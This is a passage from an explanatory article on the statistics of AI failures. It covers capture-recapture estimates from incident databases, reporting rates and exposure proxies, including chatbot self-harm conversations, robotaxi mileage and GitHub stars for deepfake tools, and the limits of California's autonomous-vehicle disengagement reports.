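The AIID and the OECD monitor both draw on news articles, so an incident that no journalist covers has little chance of appearing in either. Suppose that 1,000 failures occur and the press covers 120. List A includes a third of the covered failures (40), list B independently includes a quarter (30), and 10 appear on both. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is again 120. That is correct for the failures that made the news, but the true total is more than eight times higher.

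If both lists are also more likely to include the most famous stories, even the estimate of 120 will be too low, because the lists will overlap more. An overlap of 20, for example, would give an estimate of 60. The estimate can also be too high if the two lists tend to cover different material. A database of English-language news and one of Portuguese-language news might share few incidents, and the small overlap would inflate the estimate.

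Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured the effect of shared failures by replaying recorded AI agent sessions. A separate ledger counted every action, so the true total was known. In each run of about 330 actions, Theodoro simultaneously shut down the two relays that carried the logs. Of the 300 planned runs, 23 were excluded for technical problems such as late calls, leaving 277.

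The first estimate used two activity logs that lost records in the same outages. On average, about 56 actions per run were missing from both logs. Chapman's method added back fewer than two of them, leaving the total about 54 too low. The 95% intervals were misleadingly narrow, with a median width of 3.6 actions, and contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

For the second estimate, Theodoro combined the two logs into one list and compared it with a list of the changes still visible when the run ended. The list of visible changes missed about 40% of actions, for example because a later action had overwritten them. It was less complete than either log, but its gaps had little to do with the outages. Chapman's interval now contained the true number in 250 of the 277 runs (90%), close to the 95% it should reach. For someone studying AI incidents, an incomplete list of insurance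 claims or hospital records may therefore be more useful than a second, fuller list of news stories.

For automated vehicles, the SGO and the AIID are not fully independent either, even though one comes from companies and the other from the press. A news story can alert a company to a crash, and NHTSA checks the news for crashes that companies should have reported. Serious crashes are also more likely to appear on both lists, which causes the same error even if neither list influences the other.

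Splitting the data by severity can remove that last problem. In the following invented example, each list contains 80% of serious crashes and 10% of minor ones.

| | True number | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Minor crashes | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 900 |
| All crashes in one calculation | 1,000 | 170 | 170 | 73 | 396 |

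Separate calculations for the two groups find all 1,000 crashes, while a single calculation finds fewer than half. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) makes separate estimates of this kind, using several reporting systems. It also estimates the number of deaths separately from the number of incidents. The same distinction matters for AI data because one entry can cover a single victim or thousands.

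With three or more lists, researchers can use statistical models that allow for links between some of them, but they must still assume something about the failures that are on none. In a simulation with three logs, Theodoro raised the losses by a fifth for actions that one of the logs could not record. The share of 95% intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, and the intervals were barely wider than before. Researchers who add lists therefore still need to ask how a failure could be missing from each one.

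### From a recorded count to a range

When no suitable second list exists, a recorded count can still set a minimum. If a list contains 60 separate, genuine failures of the kind in question, at least 60 occurred. The entries need checking first. Mengesha and colleagues found that of the 12 AIID entries that matched the question about chatbots and self-harm for 2025, six were individual cases, three were composite stories and three described safety tests, in which testers had drawn out the harmful replies.

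An upper figure for the total number of failures requires a range for r. If r is between 10% and 50%, as in the earlier example of the 30 reports, the 60 recorded failures imply a total between 120 and 600, before allowing for chance. The upper figure depends entirely on the lowest value of r, so it would be 6,000 if r could be as low as 1%. The total is at least 60 whatever r is.

No estimate from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist for the share of AI incidents that reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases capture "only a fraction" of AI harms, but they give no figure. They found six individual cases in the AIID for 2025 and estimated 4 million failed chatbot conversations for the same year. Dividing the first number by the second does not give a reporting probability, because most of the 4 million are poor replies, while the news covers deaths and injuries.

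The reporting rate, r, can be high in a mature system such as aviation's. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. An AI database that relies on journalists and volunteers has no comparable network, so 91% is far too high an estimate of its r.

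A better way to estimate r is to check the list against a sample of failures from an unrelated source, such as police files or a company's complete logs. In the earlier example, list A contained 10 of the 30 incidents on list B. If list B is a fair sample, r for list A is 33%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 53%. Dividing A's 40 incidents by those limits gives a total between about 76 and 231. The upper limit is well above the 159 from Chapman's formula because the interval from that formula is symmetric around the estimate, but when the overlap is small, the true total could be further above the estimate than below it.

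Mengesha and colleagues express such ranges with an uncertainty factor, u. The true value has a 95% probability of being between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. If the analyst treats 120 to 600 as a 95% range, the central estimate is the square root of 120 × 600, or about 268, and u is about 2.2. The analyst then rules out any value below the recorded count. This changes very little here because the recorded count, 60, is already below the range. In the chatbot case, it had no practical effect because only a handful of incidents were recorded and the estimate was in the millions.

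They also decline to give an estimate when the plausible range for the number of harms spans more than a factor of 100. For example, if there are 60 recorded incidents and r could be anywhere from 0.5% to 80%, the total could be from 75 to 12,000, a factor of 160. Under their rule, the analyst should report 60 as a minimum and not estimate the total.

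## Estimating how much an AI system is used

Few companies have to disclose how much people use their AI systems. Driving comes closest to an exception, and Santoro argues that regulators can compare crashes per million miles across companies, places and periods. But the SGO doesn't collect mileage, so the miles have to come from another source.

### What companies must disclose

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to fill the gap in a letter of 28 April 2026. Drawing on its own crash study, IIHS (2026) recommended that each company report its whole fleet's monthly vehicle miles by location, in a standard format. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also told NHTSA that the SGO data are of limited use for analysis because they don't relate crashes to the number of vehicles or miles.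 NHTSA left the order unchanged when it sought to renew it that May.

California approved its own mileage requirement on the day of the IIHS letter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state already collected yearly mileage from companies testing automated vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires companies with a permit to deploy these vehicles, including as a paid robotaxi service, to report every quarter how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads. For privately owned vehicles, the company can report the total without identifying each vehicle.

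The California rule covers Levels 3 to 5, so it gives no mileage for Level 2 driver assistance. Its section on mileage doesn't require companies to report where in the state their vehicles drove, so the mileage reports alone won't show separate totals for San Francisco and Los Angeles. The DMV will be able to calculate a statewide crash rate for each company, much as Santoro describes, but outside analysts may not, because the section doesn't require the DMV to publish the reports.

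The main laws on AI incidents are even less useful for estimating exposure. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting duties in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Each duty applies only after an incident, so a company with no incidents would have nothing to report, however much its system was used. The reports can also stay confidential, so any usage figures in them might never become public. Article 72 of the EU Act does require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, which could lead them to record usage, but it doesn't specify a method. Santoro, writing in April 2026, expected the EU's incident reporting to start that August. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

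The number of organisations that have bought a system is a poor measure of how much they use it. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, according to a Harvard Business School report that Santoro cites. But employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening, and vendors don't report how much their systems are used, so the number of hiring decisions that AI affects is unknown.

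### Four tiers of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of exposure, and of harm, into four tiers according to the evidence behind them.

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source gives the figure, such as a crash register or a platform's transparency report |
| 2 | Combining proxies | Several partial sources together support an estimate |
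| 3 | Asking experts | No public figures support even a rough estimate, but experts can give a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstaining | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

A rate is only as reliable as the less reliable of its numerator and denominator. If the crash count comes from a Tier 1 register and the mileage from a Tier 2 estimate, the crash rate has Tier 2 confidence.

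Most exposure estimates for AI are in Tier 2. For example, an analyst could estimate how many people encounter fraud with cloned voices by combining census data on age with survey data on exposure to scams. Many Tier 2 estimates have the same basic form:

exposure = proxy × uses per unit of the proxy

For a chatbot, the proxy might be the number of weekly users, and the second factor would then be the number of conversations per user. An analyst who wants only the trend can ignore the second factor if it stays constant, because it cancels when one year's exposure is divided by another's. If conversations per user double, however, the growth in users understates the growth in exposure by a factor of two.

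Police use of facial recognition shows how the measure of use can determine whether a failure rate appears to rise or fall. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the share of US jurisdictions using the technology rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, by extending a trend from survey data that ended in 2020. Over roughly the same period, police searches on one commercial service doubled. If wrongful arrests had risen by half, they would have risen by 39% per jurisdiction using the technology (1.5 / 1.08). But if all police searches had doubled, wrongful arrests per search would have fallen by 25% (1.5 / 2). Mengesha and colleagues did not classify the harm or the rate.

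They also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. As with deepfake scams, they could estimate the number of possible targets (1,500 to 2,500 firms worldwide) but not the number of attempts. The number of successful attacks was also unclear. In the data they used, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and most records didn't include the firm's size.

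### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

The paper's most detailed Tier 2 estimate is for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues found no published count of conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they calculated one from four figures.

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025.
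2. About 18% of them were in the US.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60%. Dividing by this share extends the estimate to all chatbots.
4. OpenAI reported in October 2025, from an analysis of its own traffic, that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

For January 2024, the calculation is

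140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 ≈ 34 million US users a week

34 million × 0.0015 ≈ 50,000 conversations a week

The same steps give 243 million users and about 365,000 conversations a week for December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues filled in missing months by linear interpolation and estimated about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The December figure of 243 million weekly users seems too high, because only about 249 million US adults use the internet. Teenagers account for some of the users, but double counting is a more likely explanation. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini adds to the traffic of both, so dividing by ChatGPT's share counts that person twice. If more people used several chatbots in 2025 than in 2024, the number of people at risk grew by less than a factor of three.

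The 0.15% is also a share of users, not conversations, and one person may have several such conversations in a week. The method counts a conversation twice if it continues into a second week, and it assumes that the percentage was the same throughout 2024 and 2025 and on every chatbot.

To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave "undesired" replies in challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had published some of these figures as graphs or relative changes, so the researchers converted them into approximate percentages: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then multiplied the number of conversations each month by that month's percentage. The following breakdown is approximate and assumes that use rose steadily through 2025.

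| Period | Conversations | Share with a bad reply | Conversations with a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.35 million |

The three parts of 2025 total about 12 million conversations and 4 million bad replies. Harm rose by a factor of 1.67 and exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its earlier level (1.67 / 3).

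### What the self-harm trend depends on

This result says less about exposure than it appears to. Harm was calculated as exposure times an assumed share of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share:

harm / exposure = (exposure × share) / exposure = share

For 2024, dividing 2.4 million by 4 million gives back the 60% used as an input. For 2025, the result is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each part of the year. If the true figure for users in crisis were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both the exposure and the harm would double and the rate would stay the same. A constant error in the US share or in ChatGPT's share of traffic would also leave the rate unchanged. The user counts affect the total harm, but they affect the trend in the rate only through the weighting within 2025.

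The falling rate therefore depends on OpenAI's figures for difficult conversations, which may not resemble ordinary conversations. Suppose only a tenth of the conversations were that difficult, and 1% of the replies in the rest were bad in both years. The overall share of bad replies would then be 6.9% in 2024 and 4.2% in 2025. The rate would still fall, to 0.61 times its 2024 level, but the number of harmful conversations would be about an eighth of the published estimate. The trend is more reliable than the totals here because a similar error affects both years.

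Other chatbots may not have improved when ChatGPT did. If ChatGPT accounted for two-thirds of conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot still replied badly 60% of the time, the overall share would be about 42%, and the rate would fall only to 0.70 of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues are particularly concerned about platforms where users talk to invented characters. These platforms have fewer users, but their makers design them to be especially engaging. They are also popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases. The largest, Character AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. A separate estimate for teenagers or for these platforms could show a different trend.

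OpenAI's figures also have gaps. They don't cover models before GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption. Replies tend to get worse as a conversation gets longer, and some users choose an older model over the default.

Yearly totals also don't show the fall during 2025. On these assumptions, chatbots gave bad replies in more conversations in 2025 than in 2024, but the monthly number fell from about 650,000 in July to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period. Comparing quarters would have revealed this one, if the assumed shares are right.

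### Uncertainty factors and the 58.6%

For the chatbot estimate, Mengesha and colleagues chose uncertainty factors (u) of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure in both years. An exposure factor of 1.5 means that the estimate of 12 million conversations, for example, has a 95% probability range of 8 million to 18 million. They show how to calculate the effect of u on the result but give no formula for choosing it.

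They treat each quantity as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. This suits quantities that can't be negative and might be wrong by a multiple. When two such quantities have independent errors, the uncertainty factor of their ratio is

u = exp( √[ (ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)² ] )

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp reverses it. With factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the rate for one year has a factor of 2.2. Simply multiplying the two factors would give 3, which is too wide because both errors are unlikely to be at their worst, in opposite directions, at once. A comparison of two years involves four uncertain totals, and the same formula with four terms gives 3.1. The fall in the rate to 0.56 of its earlier level therefore has a 95% range from about 0.18 to 1.7. A value of 1 would mean no change, so the estimate can't rule out a constant or rising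 rate.

To classify the trend, Mengesha and colleagues draw many random values for the four totals and sort each draw into a category:

- "Mitigating" means that exposure rises and harm per exposure falls.
- "Escalating" means that both rise.
- "Concentrating" means that exposure falls and harm per exposure rises.
- "Receding" means that both fall.

A draw is "Unclassifiable" if either trend is smaller than about 5%. They report 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

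The 58.6% is easy to misread as the probability that use rose while the rate fell. Under the paper's own assumptions, that probability is about 82%. A further 14% of draws are Escalating and 4% are Unclassifiable. The published figures are different because of an adjustment that the appendix describes. For each trend, it takes the difference between the probability of a rise and the probability of a fall. This is almost exactly 1 for exposure, which nearly always rises, and about 0.69 for harm per exposure (0.823 − 0.136). The product of the two, 0.69, is the total percentage that the four named categories may share, and the rest goes to Unclassifiable. Mitigating receives 86% of the 0.69, because it accounts for 82 of the 96 percentage points that were classifiable before the adjustment:

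0.86 × 0.69 ≈ 0.59

The adjustment is meant to stop the method from assigning a category when a rate is equally likely to have risen or fallen. In that case, nearly every draw would still fit a named category, but the difference in probabilities would be zero, so the adjustment would make the whole result Unclassifiable. The 58.6% is best read as a cautious score, and the unadjusted figure as the probability that the rate fell.

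Even the 82% depends on a questionable assumption, because the simulation draws harm and exposure independently although harm was calculated from exposure. An error in the user counts would raise or lower both, with little effect on the rate. Drawing exposure and the share of bad replies separately, while keeping the overall factor of 2 for harm, would raise the probability from 82% to about 91%. The analyst would still have to choose the uncertainty factors by judgement, and the evidence for the shares would be no better.

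### Estimating miles from company announcements

Estimates for driving start from better data, but they also depend on how analysts fill the gaps. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 automated-vehicle crashes in SGO reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They used an industry association's running totals to estimate that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024, which gives 9.4 crashes per million miles. The association's figures stopped in May 2025. For the rest of that year, the researchers drew a straight line between Waymo's announcements of 100 million total miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, which gave a total of about 170 million by December.

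They then had to estimate the whole industry's miles from Waymo's. Waymo had about 49% of the industry's miles and 68% of its crash reports, and they used the average of the two as its share of miles. This gave 187 million industry miles in 2025 and a rate of 5.4 crashes per million miles. But a company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as the rest of the industry, which is one of the things a crash rate is used to find out. The rate would be about 4.4 using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68% alone. In either case, the estimated rate falls from 2024 to 2025, by between a fifth and a half.

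Some of that fall may come from the SGO's looser reporting rules, which took effect in June 2025. Mengesha and colleagues chose an uncertainty factor of 1.1 for the crash counts, which allows for only a small effect of this kind.

Dividing miles among cities is harder still. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, wanted crash rates by city to help insurers set prices. Jang counted 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, after removing duplicate reports and keeping only crashes in which the automated system was verified as engaged. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver in these areas by December 2025, and it passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Jang estimated from these totals that the cars drove about 116 million miles during the period, which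 gives 5.6 crashes per million miles.

The estimate of 116 million miles may be too low. Waymo's two announcements imply about 100 million miles in the seven months from July to February, or about 140 million over ten months at the same pace. Leaving out miles driven in other cities, as Jang did, lowers that figure, but the period also ran past February while the fleet was growing, which raises it. Jang tested totals from 100 million to 130 million, which give rates from 6.5 down to 5.0.

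Jang then allotted the miles to each city according to its share of all the miles Waymo had driven there up to December 2025.

| City | Crashes | Share of miles | Allotted miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 31.4% | 36.4 million | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 40.2% | 46.6 million | 2.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 22.2% | 25.7 million | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 6.3% | 7.3 million | 10.2 |

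Austin appears to have the highest crash rate, at 3.5 times that of Phoenix. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference, since 74 crashes in 7.29 million miles are consistent with a rate between about 8.0 and 12.7 per million miles. But allotting miles by cumulative share makes crash rates in newer markets look too high. Suppose Waymo drove 10 million miles a year in one city for five years, and 10 million in a second city that opened in the fifth year. The second city has one-sixth of the cumulative miles but half of the fifth year's miles. Allotting the fifth year's 20 million miles by cumulative share would give the second city only 3.3 million, so its crash rate would look three times as high as it was.

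Austin is a newer market than Phoenix, so its share of recent miles was probably larger than 6.3%. If its share was twice that, Austin's rate would be 5.1 crashes per million miles instead of 10.2. If the extra miles came out of Phoenix's share, the rate there would rise from 2.9 to 3.4, and Austin's would be only 1.5 times as high. Austin had 11.4% of the crashes, so its rate would be average if it also had 11.4% of the miles. The monthly reports by location that IIHS requested would show how many miles Waymo drove in each city during the period, which is the information needed to calculate the rates. California's new rule won't provide it, because Austin and Phoenix are in other states.

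A good mileage figure can still be the wrong denominator for a particular set of failures. Abraham and colleagues divided self-driving incidents in the AIID by autonomous miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was nearly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They took this as a sign that the number of incidents reflected growing use rather than worsening safety. But the decline wasn't statistically significant, and the AIID includes incidents outside California, which add to the numerator but not the denominator.

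### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfake use

For deepfakes there is no equivalent of mileage. Abraham and colleagues therefore used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can give a project a star, which works partly as a bookmark and partly as a sign of approval. The exposure proxy was the number of stars for eight major projects, with older stars counting for less. A star's weight halved every 24 months:

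weight = 0.5^(age in months / 24)

For example, 10,000 new stars and 10,000 two-year-old stars would count as 15,000. The model treats expected incidents as proportional to this total, just as expected crashes are proportional to miles. It also adjusts for media attention with an index of Google searches for "deepfake".

Most of the 296 deepfake incidents in the data occurred from 2023 onwards. After the adjustments, the model placed the main rise in risk earlier, in March 2022. Abraham and colleagues describe a shift to a higher level of risk that lasted through the 43 months to September 2025.

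GitHub stars are a much weaker proxy for use than miles. A person can star a project without running it, or make thousands of deepfakes without starring anything. People who use a commercial app or website may never visit GitHub. The number of deepfakes per star could also have changed greatly as the software became faster and easier to use. Suppose each star corresponded to 10 deepfakes in 2020 and 1,000 in 2025. If incidents per star doubled, incidents per deepfake would have fallen by 98%.

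Abraham and colleagues recognise this limitation and say that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure. They found the same shift when they repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, which makes the choice of 24 months less of a concern. But all three versions use the same stars, so their agreement can't show whether stars keep pace with use. A count of deepfakes made with even one popular tool would be a better test, because it could be compared with that tool's stars month by month.

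## What disengagement reports measure

California's disengagement reports show how much the systems were used, which most AI failure data do not. Companies testing automated vehicles told the state each year how many miles the vehicles drove themselves and how often control returned to a human. Dividing the miles by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement, which journalists, campaigners and some of the companies have used to judge progress. This figure is a poor guide to how often a system fails, because it also depends on how readily people take over and which takeovers the company reports.

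### What companies had to report

Until April 2026, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a disengagement in a car with a test driver if the technology had failed or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, switching off the system counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

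Every company with a permit to test automated vehicles on California's public roads had to file an annual report covering the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The company also reported how many miles each vehicle drove autonomously each month.

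The reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, as well as any system below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also left out driving under a deployment permit, which includes Waymo's paid robotaxi service. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. Waymo's disengagement figures for the year to November 2025 cover only 3.3 million miles.

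Test vehicles from all companies drove more than 9 million miles that year, up from 2.88 million in 2019 (California DMV, 2020). Nearly half of those miles (4.192 million) were driverless. Driverless miles have no safety driver to take over, so including them in the ratio would make a company look better without any change in its system.

### The figures that invited rankings

Waymo reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, half its 2017 rate. Its rate fell to 0.076 in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. Gardner Web's *Waymo Fares Best in Self-Driving Vehicle Disengagement Report* put Apple's 2018 rate at 871 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Claims Journal reported that Apple's cars were going about 118 miles between disengagements a year later.

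| Company | Earlier miles per disengagement | Later miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.1 (2018) | 118 (2019) |
| Waymo | 11,017 (2018) | 13,219 (2019) |
| Waymo | 29,945 (2020) | 19,234 (2025) |
| Zoox | about 1,700 (2019) | 60,682 (2025) |
| Nuro | 2,044 (2024) | 646 (2025) |

Apple's miles per disengagement rose about a hundredfold in a year when it also cut its testing sharply. Better software, easier roads or a change in what Apple counted could each explain part of the improvement. Baidu's figure rose by 8,697% in the same year, putting the company in first place, and the result drew open doubt, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. Tesla reported one 12-mile drive in 2019 with no disengagements, so its figure was infinite.

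Waymo's reported rate of disengagements per mile was 56% higher in 2025 than in 2020, although by 2025 the company was carrying paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The 2020 figure, 29,945 miles per disengagement, comes from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 2025 figure comes from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a comparison of three companies by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. A change in the mix of test driving is a more plausible explanation for the increase than a decline in the cars' performance. Once a car can handle an area without a driver, its miles there move out of testing with a safety driver. The miles that remain are more likely to involve new vehicles, new software or harder places.

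Consumer Watchdog's comparison also puts Zoox well ahead of Waymo, with 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles against Waymo's 174 in 3.3 million. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, because Zoox's 20 disengagements are consistent with a long-run average of between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, still far above Waymo's 19,234. But differences in the drivers, the roads or the reporting could explain it as easily as differences in the technology.

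### Two drivers, one system

Suppose two companies test identical systems for 10,000 miles each, and each system makes 10 faults, or one per 1,000 miles. The first company's safety driver is cautious and takes over for all 10 faults, and also 40 other times when no harm would have occurred. The second company's driver is permissive and takes over for only four of the 10 faults. The other six happen to cause no harm.

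| | Cautious driver | Permissive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 10 | 10 |
| Takeovers for faults | 10 | 4 |
| Takeovers in harmless moments | 40 | 0 |
| Miles per disengagement | 200 | 2,500 |

If both companies report every takeover, the second system looks 12.5 times better than the first, though they are the same. Neither figure is close to the true 1,000 miles per fault. The calculation behind the table is

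takeovers per mile = λ × s + h

where λ is the number of faults per mile, s is the share of faults for which the driver takes over, and h is the number of unnecessary takeovers per mile. For the cautious driver this gives 0.001 × 1 + 0.004 = 0.005, and for the permissive one 0.001 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.0004. Knowing the mileage exactly gives the total on the left, but not the three quantities on the right. Driving more miles only makes the total more precise.

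This is a worse problem than under-reporting. An incomplete list of real failures still gives a minimum for the true number, but a disengagement count can exceed the true number. The cautious driver's 50 takeovers are five times the number of faults.

Drivers often disengage the system out of caution. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that human drivers initiated about 86% of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023. Companies had told their drivers to take over if they had any doubt. Drivers also sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users or out of personal preference.

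The company then decides which takeovers to report, because the rule covered only those that safety required. Khan and colleagues note that each company had its own definition. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and disregarded cases that would have ended harmlessly. In the example above, a company that removed only the 40 harmless takeovers would report the correct figure of 1,000 miles. If it also removed five of the 10 faults because the simulated car didn't hit anything, it would report 2,000. An outsider who saw only the final count couldn't tell whether the company had removed real faults. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" for this reason.

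### Routes, incentives and crashes

Disengagement rates depend on the roads as well as the drivers. Suppose a system disengages once per 1,000 miles in a city and once per 20,000 miles on freeways. A company that drives 80% of its test miles with this system in the city will report about 1,235 miles per disengagement, while one that drives 20% there will report about 4,167. In 2019, Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs or on freeways.

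Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement, but they reported miles only by vehicle and month, so disengagement rates can't be calculated for each type of road. Khan and colleagues found that city and local streets accounted for about 60% of disengagements with a recorded location in 2022 and 24% in 2023. The cars may have driven better on those streets in 2023, or driven there less. Determining which would require separate mileage for streets and freeways.

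Ranking companies by disengagements also gives them a reason to discourage takeovers. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, said that test drivers who know the public is watching the rate will feel pressure when deciding what to do. The company with the cautious driver could raise its figure from 200 to 2,500 miles per disengagement by persuading its driver to be more permissive. If one of the 10 faults would cause a crash unless someone intervened, the cautious driver would prevent it. A permissive driver who responded to four faults at random would miss it 60% of the time. Real drivers should be better than that at recognising danger, but the change would still raise both the company's figure and the risk of a crash.

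A company can also improve its figure by testing less ambitiously, or by moving difficult tests to a state that doesn't require disclosure. In an early 2019 post, Waymo called disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing" because each one reveals a problem to fix. In the same post, it took its falling rate as a sign that its cars were improving. A year later, Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

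The link between disengagements and crashes is weak. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise counted 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in 3.67 million test miles from September 2014 to November 2018, or about 1,290 disengagements per crash. Two companies supplied roughly 147,000 of the disengagements (92%), so the ratio mostly reflects their practices.

Some crashes involve no takeover, so the faults that cause them never appear as disengagements. If an automated car brakes hard for no good reason, for example, the car behind may hit it before the safety driver can react. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research that the California State Assembly paper cites. In other cases, the disengagement itself is dangerous. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the automated system in a Pony.ai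 test car, and the car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. In a yearly total, such a shutdown counts the same as a takeover by a nervous driver on an empty road.

### What the reports were good for

The reports were valuable because they were public, appeared every year and used the same basic form for every company. In 2020, Claims Journal described them as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Consumer Watchdog argued that they gave people "a window into the state of self-driving technology", as Automotive Testing Technology International reported in 2018. The lawyer Jim McPherson thought some of the companies' objections were valid but others were disingenuous, because the companies could have explained the circumstances of each disengagement more fully.

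The California DMV said the reports were meant to give insight into each company's operations and were not designed for comparing companies. A trend within one company is easier to interpret than a difference between companies, provided its routes, drivers and reporting rules stay much the same. A sudden rise like Nuro's, from 103 disengagements to 244 over fewer miles, is a reason to ask what changed, but it doesn't establish that the system got worse.

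The causes listed in disengagement reports can be useful even when the disengagement rate isn't. Khan and colleagues sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports into seven groups of causes. The largest, at about 24%, was prediction, or anticipating what other road users will do. Planning the car's own path came next at 21%, followed by perception and general system problems at 17% each. An engineer could use this breakdown to decide what to fix, and a regulator to decide what to ask about.

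The combined percentages reflect Apple more than the industry, because Apple filed 73% of all the reports for 2022 and 49% for 2023. Companies also reused wording, so the 8,216 reports for 2022 contained only 238 distinct descriptions. Following one company removes Apple's influence, but changes from year to year are still hard to interpret. aiMotive attributed 30% of its 2022 disengagements to localisation, or working out where the car is, and none in 2023. The company may have fixed the fault, although a new route or a different way of describing causes would produce the same change.

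### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A takeover hides what the system would have done next. To estimate it, a company can replay the event in a simulator without the human's intervention. This is a counterfactual simulation, meaning that it asks what would have happened if one thing had been different. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes Waymo's method:

1. Take the recorded movements of the car and everyone around it, up to the moment of the takeover.
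2. Replace the human's driving with the predicted response of the automated system.
3. Run the scene forward for a few seconds.
4. Check for a collision, a near miss or other poor driving.

Because a replay begins with real traffic, it can be much more realistic than an invented scene. Waymo uses single replays to find and test software changes, and combines many to estimate how its cars would have performed without safety drivers. If 50 replays from 10,000 miles produced two collisions, the estimate would be two per 10,000 miles, plus any collisions that actually happened. This estimate is much closer to a failure rate than the count of 50 takeovers is.

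The result depends on how the simulated people behave. Imagine that an automated car pulls out 30 metres in front of another car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), and the safety driver stops it. In the replay, the automated car keeps going and blocks the lane. Suppose the other driver reacts after t seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The distance needed to stop is

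15 × t + 15² / (2 × 6) = 15t + 18.75 metres

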